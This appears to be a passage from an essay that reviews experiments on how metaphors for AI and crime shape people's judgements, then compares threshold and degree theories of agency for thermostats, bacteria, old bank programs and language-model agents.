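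In further experiments with people recruited online, changing a single word in the first sentence was enough to produce a similar gap, of 71 to 54 percent. But the gap disappeared when people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor. The metaphor also had no effect on which issue people chose to investigate when it came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by organising the information that follows it. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), they found that the metaphor still had an effect when people chose from a list of solutions.

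Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, followed up the 2013 experiments and added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem". They found no effect of the metaphor in any of four experiments. The first three, with about 250 people each, could easily have missed a small effect, so the researchers analysed 1,026 people in the fourth. These people ranked five measures, and their top two included an average of 1.05 enforcement measures when the report called crime a "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". In the two experiments that also recorded people's opinions beforehand, reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the report used.

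Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had changed their minds about one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch programmes. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, people had rated these programmes at 59 in the earlier research but at 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined data from the fourth experiment with data from a new one they ran. When they counted neighbourhood watch as reform, 34.0 percent of people chose enforcement after "beast" and 29.6 percent after "virus". When they counted it as enforcement, the effect reversed. The new classification is defensible, but a result that reverses with the coding of one answer is weak evidence. The older rating also came from only 35 people.

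Their other new experiment avoided this problem by offering only two options, more street patrols or education reform. Of 521 people, 61.0 percent chose patrols after "beast" and 53.4 percent after "virus". About 54 percent chose the option that matched their metaphor, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This is a very small effect (*w* = 0.09, where 0.1 is conventionally "small" and 0.3 "medium"), and an experiment of this size has about an even chance of detecting it. Political party mattered much more, since 71 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats chose patrols. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported in 2011 that the metaphor mattered more than party.

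Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, repeated the first experiment with 115 German speakers, mostly students. They found the expected difference among people who clearly favoured either reform or enforcement, but only with a one-sided test (*p* = 0.034). The difference was not statistically significant when they included people who gave equal weight to both, as in the original analysis.

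Together, these experiments suggest that a single metaphor can shift opinion slightly in some circumstances, and that the 18-point gap found in 2011 was probably an overestimate. Beasts and viruses are both biological, but people associate them with opposite policies, so anyone predicting the effect of describing AI biologically has to specify which organism they mean.

### One chatbot under several descriptions

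Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to plan a trip from Montreal by chatting with what they believed was a bot. Customer-service workers wrote the replies, without knowing how the researchers had described the bot to each person. Some people read that the bot was modelled after a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and others that it was modelled after a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant". A control group read no metaphor. The researchers analysed data from 140 people.

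After the chat, people who had read one of the two low-competence descriptions were more willing to keep using the bot, at 4.25 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.42 for the high-competence descriptions. Competence in the metaphor accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in their answers. The researchers found no significant differences in the kinds of words people used, so they attributed the result to expectations. People are impressed when a bot described as a toddler can book a flight, but disappointed when one described as a professional doesn't know the luggage allowance. Separately, people chatted for about four minutes longer with a bot they expected to be warm, and were more willing to cooperate with it.

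But a low-competence description also made people less interested in trying the bot. Another 80 people, who saw only a description, rated their interest at 1.5 out of 5 when the description suggested low competence and 2.95 when it suggested high competence.

The groups were small, with only about 20 people for each metaphor in the later studies, and the researchers measured what people said they would do after one short task. The bot was actually a person and performed as well as one, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would forgive a "toddler" that made a toddler's mistakes. It is now mainly of historical interest, because people in 2020 had little experience of capable chatbots, and someone who uses a language model every day may pay less attention to how a company describes it.

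### Machine, tool or companion

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, based on Dennett's three stances. The researchers made three videos about language models, each under five minutes long. The physical-stance video explained how the machinery produces text, the design-stance video presented the models as tools for particular tasks, and the intentional-stance video presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. In November 2024, 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none, then rated on a seven-point scale how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

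The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, from 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings of emotional capacities rose from 1.62 to 2.15, and ratings of cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning, rose from 4.47 to 5.00. People may have been partly repeating what they had just heard, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities the video mentioned. Most people who watched the companion video still gave low ratings for emotion. The machine and tool videos made no clear difference to these ratings, perhaps because people already thought of language models in roughly those terms.

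People trusted the models' output most after the tool video, at 4.77 out of 7, and least after the companion video, at 4.31. This counts against a simple version of Simperl's warning, though a five-minute video is very different from months of conversation with a product sold as a friend.

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people, and the companion video had much the same effect on their beliefs. Participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of written answers from a fictitious language model called Theta. They agreed with Theta about 75 percent of the time whichever video they had seen. The groups differed only in how often they accepted answers that contradicted themselves. People who had watched the machine video accepted 57 percent of these, compared with 62 percent for all participants. Their greater suspicion did not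 necessarily make them more accurate, because half of the self-contradictory answers reached the right conclusion. Participants' answers also had no consequences for them, and Theta's answers contradicted themselves much more often than a real system's would.

### The public's own metaphors

Experimenters choose the metaphors that participants read, which may not be the ones participants would come up with on their own. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead asked about a thousand Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. They collected responses in twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, and kept 11,790 responses.

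To group the answers, the researchers used a language model to turn each one into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar lists. A program then found 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 groups. For example, the group "synthesizer" included answers about stringing ideas together and answers about a chef combining ingredients. Lastly, they assigned each leftover answer to the nearest group if the answer was close enough. The most common groups were "tool" and "brain", with about 10 percent each, followed by "search engine", "assistant", "robot" and "computer". "Thief" had only 0.5 percent.

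The metaphors "teacher", "friend", "assistant", "child", "robot" and "god" became more common over the period, while "computer", "search engine", "synthesizer" and "mirror" became less common. The share of human-like metaphors, measured with AnthroScore, rose by 34 percent. The metaphors' warmth scores rose by 41 percent, and their competence scores fell by 8 percent.

These trends are based on only twelve monthly figures, and different people answered each month. White participants made up 74 percent of the sample in May 2023 but 56 percent in February 2024, and participants of other races tended to give warmer and more human-like metaphors than White participants did. Some of the rise may come from this change in who answered. The rise may also not have lasted. Chen and colleagues found that people's ratings of language models' cognitive abilities fell slightly between their two experiments,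 in late 2024 and mid-2025, while ratings of emotional abilities hardly changed.

People's metaphors for AI were related to how much they trusted it and how willing they were to adopt it. Age, gender, race and use of AI tools explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphor groups explained another 3 percent, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence another 6 percent. For willingness to adopt AI, the figures were 10, 2 and 5 percent. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Cheng and colleagues point out that their data cannot show whether the metaphors cause the attitudes or the reverse. Someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief.

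### Biological metaphors and human-like ones

Most of the metaphors in the AI studies compare AI to a person or an object. People can see a system as human-like without thinking of it as an organism. The companion video raised ratings of thought and emotion, but ratings of physiological capacities stayed near the bottom of the scale.

The public survey comes closest to separating the two. Cheng and colleagues had a "lifeform" group, which included plants and ecosystems, and an "animal" group, in which people compared AI to a dog in training or a tame wolf. Together these made up less than 4 percent of the answers, and neither showed a clear trend. But the total depends heavily on which groups count as biological. Adding the brain and child groups, since a brain is an organ and a child grows, would bring it to about 17 percent. One person compared AI to a jungle, as Hillis had, and the researchers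 put jungles with oceans and outer space under "unexplored realm". The "animal" group also scored fairly high for human-likeness, probably because people often call a dog "he", so AnthroScore does not cleanly separate animals from people.

None of these studies isolates the effect of describing a computing system biologically. The crime experiments compared two biological metaphors, Khadpe and colleagues compared human roles, and the three videos used the metaphors of a machine, a tool and a companion. A direct test could give two groups accounts of a language model that differ only in whether engineers "built" or "grew" it, with neither account mentioning a mind. Researchers could then ask both groups whether the developers should be able to explain a fault and whether the developers were to blame for it. This would test Dijkstra's complaint, which is plausible but not yet supported by direct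 evidence.

Such a test would measure the influence of the word "grew", not its accuracy, and an inaccurate description can still be influential. In one of the travel-bot studies, people who had read no metaphor judged the bot to be about as competent as a "recent graduate". "Toddler" was therefore the least accurate of the five descriptions in that study, but the people who had read it were the most willing to keep using the bot. To compare the accuracy of two descriptions, researchers would need to have people predict a system's behaviour using each one, then check the predictions against what the system does.

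## Theories on which agency begins at a threshold

Defenders of the threshold view try to state a condition that settles whether a program is an agent, regardless of what people call it. The table applies four of these conditions to the four test cases. Most of the theorists discuss only one or two of the cases, so several verdicts are inferences from their conditions.

| Condition | Thermostat | Bacterium | Old bank program | Language-model agent |
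|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on beliefs and intentions | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Individuality, asymmetry and norms of its own | No | Yes | No | No |
| Organisational closure, with parts that control its interactions | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rules that change with its own activity (necessary, not sufficient) | Not in ordinary models | Met | Not without its programmers | Depends on the description |

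### Acting on beliefs and intentions

The philosopher Donald Davidson, whose essays shaped the standard view of action, distinguished what people do from what merely happens to them. He held that a person is the agent of an event if she did it intentionally under some true description of it. A woman who spills her coffee on purpose has acted. If she thought the cup contained tea and meant to spill the tea, she still acted, although she did not spill coffee intentionally. If somebody jogged her arm, the spill only happened to her. On his account, doing something intentionally requires a reason, which consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and that reason must cause what the person does.

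The desire and belief also have to cause the action in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand opens. A desire and a matching belief caused the hand to open, but the climber did not let go intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what "the right way" is, so even the best-known threshold for agency is not fully defined.

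Thermostats and bacteria do not meet this condition if they have no beliefs. Which animals meet it depends on what a belief is. Davidson thought that a creature has beliefs only if it understands that beliefs can be false, and that it can understand this only if it shares a language with others. This view implies that dogs and young infants have no beliefs, and many philosophers who accept the rest of his account reject it.

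Language-model agents use language, so Davidson's argument about dogs does not exclude them in the same way. Hattiangadi has a different reason for denying that language models have beliefs. According to Facal, she regards them as statistical systems that reproduce patterns in linguistic data, and argues that something can behave like an agent without the capacities that make agency possible. But knowing how a model learned is not enough to know which internal states it ended up with. When Anthropic's researchers replaced a model's Texas features with California ones, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is at least somewhat like changing a belief. Dennett, who judged belief by how well the intentional stance predicts behaviour, might count the agent as a believer. Two people who accept Davidson's threshold can therefore disagree about whether a language-model agent meets it,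 because they disagree about what counts as belief.

### An individual with norms of its own

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, wanted a definition that did not presuppose a mind. They complain that researchers in AI and robotics usually define agents with words such as "perceiving", "acting" and "goal", which are as unclear as "agent" itself. They start from a description that they expect few people to dispute: an agent does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They derive three conditions from it:

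- Individuality: the system itself, rather than an observer, separates itself from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
- Normativity: the system regulates this activity according to norms, so that the activity can go well or badly.

They support the first condition with a regress argument. Someone may call a table, a lamp, a pen and a computer a "workplace", but only because it suits them to group these objects. The parts of a clock are joined, but which of them belong to it "as a clock" still depends on people's interest in telling the time. If every individual needed an observer to mark it off, each observer would need another observer, without end. Some things must therefore mark themselves off, as a cell does when it builds its own membrane.

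The regress argument shows that some individuals define themselves, but not that every agent has to. A person could decide what counts as part of a robot, and the robot might still satisfy the other two conditions. To exclude it, Barandiaran and colleagues need to connect individuality to norms by claiming that things can go well or badly for a system only if it has to keep itself in existence.

Asymmetry is hard to define. One proposal is that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, as a bacterium does when it swims but not when a current carries it. But a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and steers with slight movements of its wings, and gliding to a target seems to be an action. A second, statistical proposal is that changes inside the agent regularly come before changes in its relation to the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues think this is also inadequate,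 partly because the usual measures assume data whose statistical properties stay constant over time. They require the agent as a whole to adjust its interaction with its surroundings, wherever the energy comes from.

The tremors of Parkinson's disease, another of their examples, suggest why norms matter too. A tremor starts inside the patient's body and moves things outside it, but it is not an attempt at anything, so it cannot fail the way a bacterium's search for food can. A bacterium that fails to find food may starve.

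They combine these conditions to define an agent as a self-maintaining organisation that adjusts its interaction with its environment and so helps to sustain itself. They think even very simple precursors of cells could qualify. The definition does not mention carbon or cells, so something not alive could also qualify in principle.

At the May 2026 symposium, Barandiaran argued that language models lack this kind of organisation and described current AI as intelligence without agency. Clémence Bergerot, a doctoral researcher, applied almost the same three conditions to programs that learn from rewards, and found a rudimentary form of each. Such a program is distinct from its environment, affects it and pursues rewards, but designers decide where the program ends, what it can do and what earns a reward. Bergerot concluded that artificial systems have agency-like capacities to varying degrees.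 The conclusion depends on how strictly one requires the boundary and the norms to be the system's own.

### Organisational closure and assigned goals

In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda sets out and criticises a more detailed theory of self-maintaining organisation by the philosophers Álvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. Their basic unit is the constraint, a part that channels a process, such as an enzyme that speeds up a particular reaction or a membrane that keeps chemicals together. A cell has organisational closure because its constraints maintain one another. Enzymes help to make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart.

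Agency also requires that some of these constraints control the system's interactions with its surroundings. The standard example is the flagellum, the rotating tail that drives a bacterium through water. It takes the bacterium to food, which provides the energy and materials to maintain the whole cell, including the flagellum.

A candle flame also keeps itself going, because its heat melts and vaporises more wax, but it has no distinct parts that make and maintain one another. An ecosystem may come closer, since its species can maintain conditions that other species need. But it has closure without agency unless some of its parts control how the whole interacts with its surroundings.

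This theory provides a reason for saying that a program's goals are not its own:

1. A goal is a system's own if pursuing it helps to maintain the system.
2. Keeping a room warm does not maintain the thermostat, and calculating interest correctly does not repair the bank's program.
3. People maintain both because they want warm rooms and correct accounts.
4. So the goals are the people's, and the devices are means to them.

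The argument from closure differs from Cossette-Lefebvre's objection that other people assign AI systems their goals. A nurse who follows a hospital's rota is still an agent, and a bacterium did not choose to need sugar. Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, whose biology and upbringing shape what they want. A language-model agent also sets many intermediate goals that no user mentioned, such as finding out why a test failed. The origin of a goal is therefore a poor test of whose goal it is. The argument from closure avoids this problem because it depends on what happens to the system if the system fails.

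However, the theory has trouble with goals that work against a living thing's own survival. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies, and a hunger striker refuses food to pursue a political goal. Fulda also objects that the theory makes norms all-or-nothing, because it derives them from the conditions for a system's existence, whereas an animal can function badly for years without dying. An animal that fails to catch an insect, for example, has failed at something but usually survives.

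A defender could reply that catching insects in general keeps the animal alive, and that a self-maintaining system can also acquire goals that do nothing for its survival. This is reasonable, but it means that a goal can be a system's own without helping to maintain the system, contrary to what step 4 assumes. The defender then has to explain why the fact that a hunger striker's body maintains itself in other respects makes her goal her own, while a program's goal cannot be its own. Perhaps only something that can be harmed has anything at stake, but this adds a claim about interests to the theory of closure.

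The theory leaves open the possibility that machines could qualify in the future. A language-model agent that earned money and used it to rent the servers it ran on would have a goal that helped keep it running. It would still produce none of its own hardware, so its closure would be far from complete.

### Rules that change with use

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a test that can rule out agency but cannot prove it. They distrust behaviour as evidence because it depends partly on circumstances. For example, the best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards. They look instead at how a system turns its input *I* into its output *R*, and distinguish three classes.

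A Class I system reacts without memory:

*R*(*t*) = *α*(*t*) *I*(*t*) + *ε*(*t*)

Here *α* is a gain, the number by which the system multiplies its input, and *ε* is random error. The gain may change over time, but not because of the input. Anyone who knows the gain can work backwards from the output to the input. For example, if the gain is 2, the output is 6 and there is no error, the input must have been 3.

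A Class II system applies a fixed transformation *T*:

*R*(*t*) = *T*[*I*(*t*)] + *ε*(*t*)

*T* can filter or reshape the input so that it cannot be recovered from the output. The system can also have an internal state that depends on earlier inputs. One example is the memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current previously applied to it.

In a Class III system the transformation itself changes:

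*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + *ε*ₜ

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

After each output, a second rule, *G*, revises *T*. Suppose *T* multiplies its input by 2, and *G* halves the multiplier whenever the output exceeds 10. An input of 6 produces 12, so *G* reduces the multiplier to 1, and the next input of 6 produces 6. The system has become less sensitive because of its own activity. Kagan and colleagues hold that every agent must have at least this kind of adaptability.

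Simulations of one device from each class produced different plots of output against input. The Class I device's output fell along two fixed lines. An ordinary memristor traced a loop, because its response depended on what had come before, and it retraced the same loop in each cycle. A memristor that slowly adjusted its own sensitivity traced a loop that drifted. As the input signal's frequency rose, the adjusting memristor's gain also rose, while the ordinary memristor's gain settled at a constant value. The simulations show that simple circuits can display these differences clearly, but measuring them in a brain or a large program would be much harder.

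The scheme's classification of thermostats is confusing. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" under Class II, but "bang-bang" is engineers' usual term for control that is either fully on or fully off. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees gives the same output at 15 degrees as at 17, so nobody can work out the temperature from its output, and it should be in Class II. But it has no memory, which suggests Class I. Many thermostats avoid constant switching by having two settings, such as turning on at 19 degrees and off at 21. At 20 degrees, whether the heating is on depends on what happened earlier, so these thermostats have a memory and clearly belong in Class II. The simulated "thermostat" does not clarify the classification, because it follows a fixed schedule regardless of its input.

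The line between Classes I and II therefore combines two properties, memory and the loss of information, that can occur separately. This does not refute the proposed condition for agency, which separates Class II from Class III, because neither thermostat meets it. But some modern thermostats record how long a house takes to warm up and start the heating earlier or later accordingly. These seem to fit the Class III equations, although Kagan and colleagues place even a thermostat that adjusts its own threshold in Class I.

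The line between Classes II and III has a more serious problem. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that a memristor's response changes with its internal state, but put it in Class II because the form and parameters of its governing law stay fixed. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity also changes according to a fixed law, though. More generally, let *S*ₜ stand for whatever determines how a Class III system responds at time *t*. Its equations then become:

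*R*ₜ = *F*(*S*ₜ, *I*ₜ) + *ε*ₜ

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*S*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

*F* and *G* never change, so this describes a fixed law with a changing internal state, much like the ordinary memristor's. The system's class depends on whether one counts the changing quantity as part of the rule or the state. Distinguishing slow-changing rules from fast-changing states would make the difference a matter of degree. Kagan and colleagues deny that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, yet their classes seem to require a similar choice.

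How a language model is classified depends on what counts as its rule. After training, its weights usually stay fixed, but its context, the text it is working from, grows with every word it produces. If the weights are the rule and the context is the state, the model is in Class II. If the rule includes the context as well, each output revises the rule, as Class III requires. Kagan and colleagues list recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, under Class III. But the classification of a recurrent network with fixed weights also depends on whether its internal state counts as part of the rule.

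The second classification seems fairer if the point is whether a system's past changes how it acts. An agent that has recorded a failed command in its context may respond differently to the same request, and where engineers store that change does not seem to matter. If the connections between a person's neurons stopped changing for a minute but the neurons fired as usual, the person would presumably still be an agent. But an ordinary memristor also qualifies under this classification, so the condition excludes very little.

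The bacterium *E. coli* is an easier case because it adjusts the sensitivity of its receptors as it swims. The bank's program stores new data every second, but its written rules change only when programmers edit them.

### Is biological agency a useful concept?

In *Biological agency* (2025), James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, and Richard Gawne raise a more basic objection to theories that count bacteria as agents. They call the idea of biological agency "a concept without a research program". They mainly criticize the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain.

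They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness and see no third for a theory of biological agency to explain. One is adaptation, in which organisms behave in ways that promoted their ancestors' survival and reproduction. The other depends on mental representations of goals, which perhaps only a few animals with complex nervous systems have.

DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that behaviour alone does not reveal a goal. Animals tend towards death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but nobody thinks that death is their goal. Human judgements about what benefits an animal are no more reliable. Male *Antechinus*, which are small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they damage their organs and die soon afterwards. Biologists have to count offspring to find out whether this is adaptive. Natural selection provides a standard for judging such cases, and DiFrisco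 and Gawne do not think "agency" provides another.

DiFrisco and Gawne object to self-determination because no experiment can show that the whole organism, rather than some part or property of it, caused an effect. A biologist can disable a protein or change a cell's temperature and see what happens, but cannot alter the whole organism without altering its parts. DiFrisco and Gawne would describe a bacterium's switch from digesting glucose to digesting lactose as a system moving from one stable state to another, and calling the switch a choice adds nothing that they can test.

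The science writer Philip Ball calls their critique a category error. His paper *A response to ‘Biological agency’* accepts that some advocates of agency have made excessive claims, but defends agency as a phenomenon that needs a mechanistic explanation, not a rival to such explanations. Biologists accept that photosynthesis is real even though it consists of molecules absorbing light and passing on electrons. Natural selection does not fully explain the traits it produces, either. It helps to explain why animals have eyes, but explaining how eyes work requires optics and neuroscience.

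Ball applies the same reasoning to a fox chasing a hare. Selection explains why foxes chase hares, but it does not predict which way a particular hare will turn, or whether a fox with cubs to look after will chase it. Those outcomes depend on how each animal combines information about the terrain, its tiredness and its other needs. Ball wants a theory of agency to identify what such processes have in common across species.

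DiFrisco and Gawne could accept most of this and say that neuroscientists and animal behaviour researchers are already doing the work. Photosynthesis is a useful concept partly because biologists can measure it, for example by how much oxygen a leaf gives off. Nobody has a comparable measure of agency. Ball's reply therefore answers the charge that agency is unreal, but it answers less well the charge that agency lacks a research programme.

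The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work with Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh was one of the main targets, answers the criticism in Ball's Quanta Magazine essay *Is Life Just Different?*. She says there is nothing "spooky" about their proposal, because they regard agency as the physical outcome of natural processes and do not attribute desires or intentions to organisms. In 2022 the three defined agency as a living system's capacity to contribute to its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating its structures and activities in response to conditions. Sultan thinks the hypothesis that agency is widespread can be tested.

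That answers the suspicion that "agency" brings in a hidden mind. But if any organism that regulates itself is an agent by definition, finding that organisms regulate themselves confirms very little. A test would need a prediction that biologists who study development without the concept would not make. Sultan and colleagues say their approach draws attention to inheritance beyond genes and to how organisms interact with their environments, but other biologists can study both without speaking of agents. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who defends biological agency, agrees that it is "a really key question" what the concept adds. Mitchell's colleague Henry Potter thinks the main task is to develop ways to measure the different dimensions of agency.

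Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, argue that explanations in terms of goals can still be useful because they can be shorter and need less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. These benefits are more modest than those Sultan and colleagues claim, and they do not require every organism to literally be an agent.

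DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism applies less directly to organisational closure. They note that theorists of closure define agency through cellular processes that biologists can explain without the concept of agency. In their view, such a definition may describe something real, but the word "agency" is not essential to it.

### Differences in kind and gradual origins

Closure theorists can reply that a difference in organisation may be a difference in kind, whether or not biologists need a special word for it. A thermostat and a bacterium both correct deviations from some state, but only the bacterium's parts produce one another. Making the thermostat more accurate or adding sensors would not bring it closer to producing itself. This is a good argument against ranking everything by how complex or flexible its behaviour is.

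Fulda compares two ways of defining a natural kind. Gold is the element with 79 protons in each atom, and no element comes between it and its neighbours. Honey, water and milk all have viscosity, a resistance to flowing, despite their different molecules, and physicists identify it by how the fluid behaves. Closure theorists treat agency like gold and define it by its internal structure. Fulda prefers to define it by a pattern of behaviour, in which an agent responds to the opportunities and obstacles around it as its goal requires, and would have responded differently if the circumstances had required it. On this view, closure explains how organisms produce the pattern but does not define agency. Fulda accepts that such a definition leaves borderline cases.

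Even if agency is more like gold, self-producing organisation must have developed from chemistry that lacked it, presumably in small steps. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces such a history from self-maintaining protocells, the simple precursors of cells, to human autonomy. If there was no first agent, it may seem that agency must always have been present to some degree.

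A property can evolve gradually and still have been completely absent at the start, so a gradual origin of agency does not imply that its earliest precursors had a little of it. DiFrisco and Gawne point out that flight evolved gradually in birds, but that it is not useful to say that their wingless dinosaur ancestors could fly a little. They use the example to argue against attributing low degrees of cognition to bacteria, and a closure theorist can use it to argue against attributing low degrees of agency to the chemicals that preceded cells.

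Small chemical changes can also have abrupt effects, such as determining whether a protocell lasts. For example, a protocell might lose 10 percent of its membrane every hour and replace it through its own reactions. If the reactions produce only 9 percent an hour, the protocell shrinks until it disappears, but a slightly better catalyst that raises this to 11 percent makes it grow.

However, the position of this line depends on the surroundings. If the surrounding water supplies another 2 percent an hour, the first protocell grows too, although it makes no more of its membrane than before. Modern organisms also depend on outside supplies. Humans have to get vitamin C from food, while most other mammals make their own, and some bacteria that live inside other cells can no longer make many of the molecules they need. No organism produces everything it is made of, so closure theorists have to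 say which parts a system must produce for itself and how much outside help is too much. If these questions have no exact answers, the threshold is not sharp, but a bacterium can still differ in kind from a thermostat.

The argument from organisation also does not show which of the proposed thresholds is correct. Bacteria differ in organisation from thermostats, creatures with beliefs differ in organisation from bacteria, and both could be differences in kind. Davidson placed the threshold at intention because he wanted to distinguish spilling coffee from having one's arm jogged. Barandiaran and colleagues placed it at self-maintenance because they wanted to explain how action could arise before there were minds. Each threshold suits its purpose, and neither purpose is a reason for the other side to move its threshold.

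## Theories on which agency comes in degrees

Defenders of the degree view can accept that a bacterium produces its own parts and a thermostat does not, but they deny that this or any other difference alone determines which of the two is an agent.

### Gradual evolution

In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett (1996) traces agency back to the first molecules complex enough to do things, such as copying themselves. Those molecules did not know what they were doing, and people descend from them. Each generation in between differed only slightly from its parents, so it would be strange if one parent had no agency and its offspring had the full amount. Dennett concludes that agency arrived gradually.

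Elsewhere Dennett argues against the demand for sharp beginnings with a puzzle from the philosopher David Sanford. If every mammal had a mammal for a mother, there could be no mammals, because each would need an endless line of mammal ancestors and the Earth is not old enough for that. Since mammals exist, some mammal must have had a mother that was not quite a mammal. Nobody can say which mammal that was, and biologists don't need to know.

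The puzzle is a good reason not to expect a first agent. But it gives no support to the idea that some agents are more fully agents than others, because being a mammal does not work that way. Biologists might argue for ever about an extinct creature that was halfway to being a mammal, yet a whale is just as much a mammal as a dog. A vague boundary means only that there are borderline cases. A property comes in degrees if things that clearly have it can differ in how much of it they have, as two people can both be plainly tall and one still be taller. (A probability that something is an agent is different again. An even chance that a parcel contains a book does not mean that it contains half a book.)

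Dennett has a better argument for degrees in *True Believers*. Dennett starts with a simple thermostat, whose mechanism could just as well regulate a water tank, and imagines improving it step by step. Engineers might add a camera to detect whether anyone is shivering, and then several ways to warm the house, including ordering fuel. With each addition, the mechanism could do fewer other jobs without being rebuilt, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its internal states are about this house and its temperature. Dennett sees no point at which the states suddenly become about them.

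This argument does show that a system's states can represent its surroundings more or less definitely. But someone who thinks an agent needs goals of its own will reply that, even with many cameras, the improved thermostat still heats the house to serve its owner's goals.

Fulda defines agency by a pattern of behaviour and also describes a continuum, from adaptive agents such as bacteria to cognitive ones. The range of circumstances to which an agent can adjust may well vary smoothly. A bacterium can swim on or change direction, whereas a hungry crow can dig, steal, or come back later. Somewhere along this range, though, some animals begin to try out actions mentally before risking them. That may be a new ability rather than more of an old one, so behaviour could vary continuously even if the processes that produce it differ in kind.

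### Infants, chatbots and brakes

Symons and Abumusab argue that a single threshold for agency fits the facts badly. If agents must act on beliefs and intentions the way adults do, it is doubtful that dolphins, bonobos or human infants are agents, and even adults may not always qualify. Yet a small child or a chimpanzee that grabs a toy from someone means to get the toy, even if it understands little about the consequences.

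Such cases count only against demanding thresholds. If the threshold is self-maintenance, for instance, infants, dolphins and bacteria all qualify as agents. Symons and Abumusab also rely on an undemanding threshold when they argue that chatbots are minimal agents, because they apply the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues to conversation. On their account, a chatbot is a distinct party to the conversation, it shapes its replies according to its own built-in constraints, and it follows norms, such as the 23 rules that developers gave a chatbot called Sparrow. Barandiaran, however, denies that language models meet the threshold for agency.

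Symons and Abumusab also object to thresholds on practical grounds, because they get in the way of the ethics of technology. Suppose a Tesla crashes while its autopilot is steering. To divide the blame between the driver and the developers, investigators have to separate the driver's decisions from the car's, and Symons and Abumusab think this is harder for people who begin by declaring that the car is not an agent. The car's abilities also depend on where it is. It may do well on a quiet motorway and badly in a busy city, where it may lack information about what local drivers and pedestrians expect when an ambulance needs to get past. Anti-lock brakes are a simpler example. When a wheel is about to lock, a control unit releases and reapplies the brake faster than the driver could consciously follow, so the driver cannot be morally responsible for each adjustment.

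But investigators can establish all this without using the word "agent". They need to know what controlled the wheels at each moment, what information it had, and who could have overridden it. An engineer who thinks brakes are never agents can answer these questions as well as one who thinks they are agents to a very small degree. The complaint is more convincing as a warning about bad habits, since people who have decided that the driver was the only agent in the car may not ask what the software did. They ought to ask even if agency has a sharp threshold.

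### Telling AI systems apart

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the usual definitions of agency classify all AI systems alike, with no distinction between diagnostic software and a humanoid robot. Longin considers programs that follow rules written by people, programs that learn from data, and hybrids of the two. Longin thinks none of them is an agent on Davidson's strict definition, because any meaning in their internal states comes from outside. On the inclusive definition of Barandiaran and colleagues, Longin thinks all of them are agents, because each has hardware or software that sets it apart from its surroundings, uses computing resources to affect them, and pursues some target, such as making fewer errors.

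Barandiaran and colleagues would reject this reading of their conditions, since they require a system to mark off its own boundary and generate its own norms. But if no current AI system meets these stricter requirements, their definition does not distinguish one AI system from another, so Longin's complaint still applies.

A definition of agency may not need to distinguish between robots with different abilities. The definition of a mammal excludes all lizards, however much they differ, and nobody concludes from this that being a mammal comes in degrees. Zoologists have other words for the differences between lizards. Engineers could similarly say that one robot is more flexible than another, or plans better, without deciding whether either is an agent.

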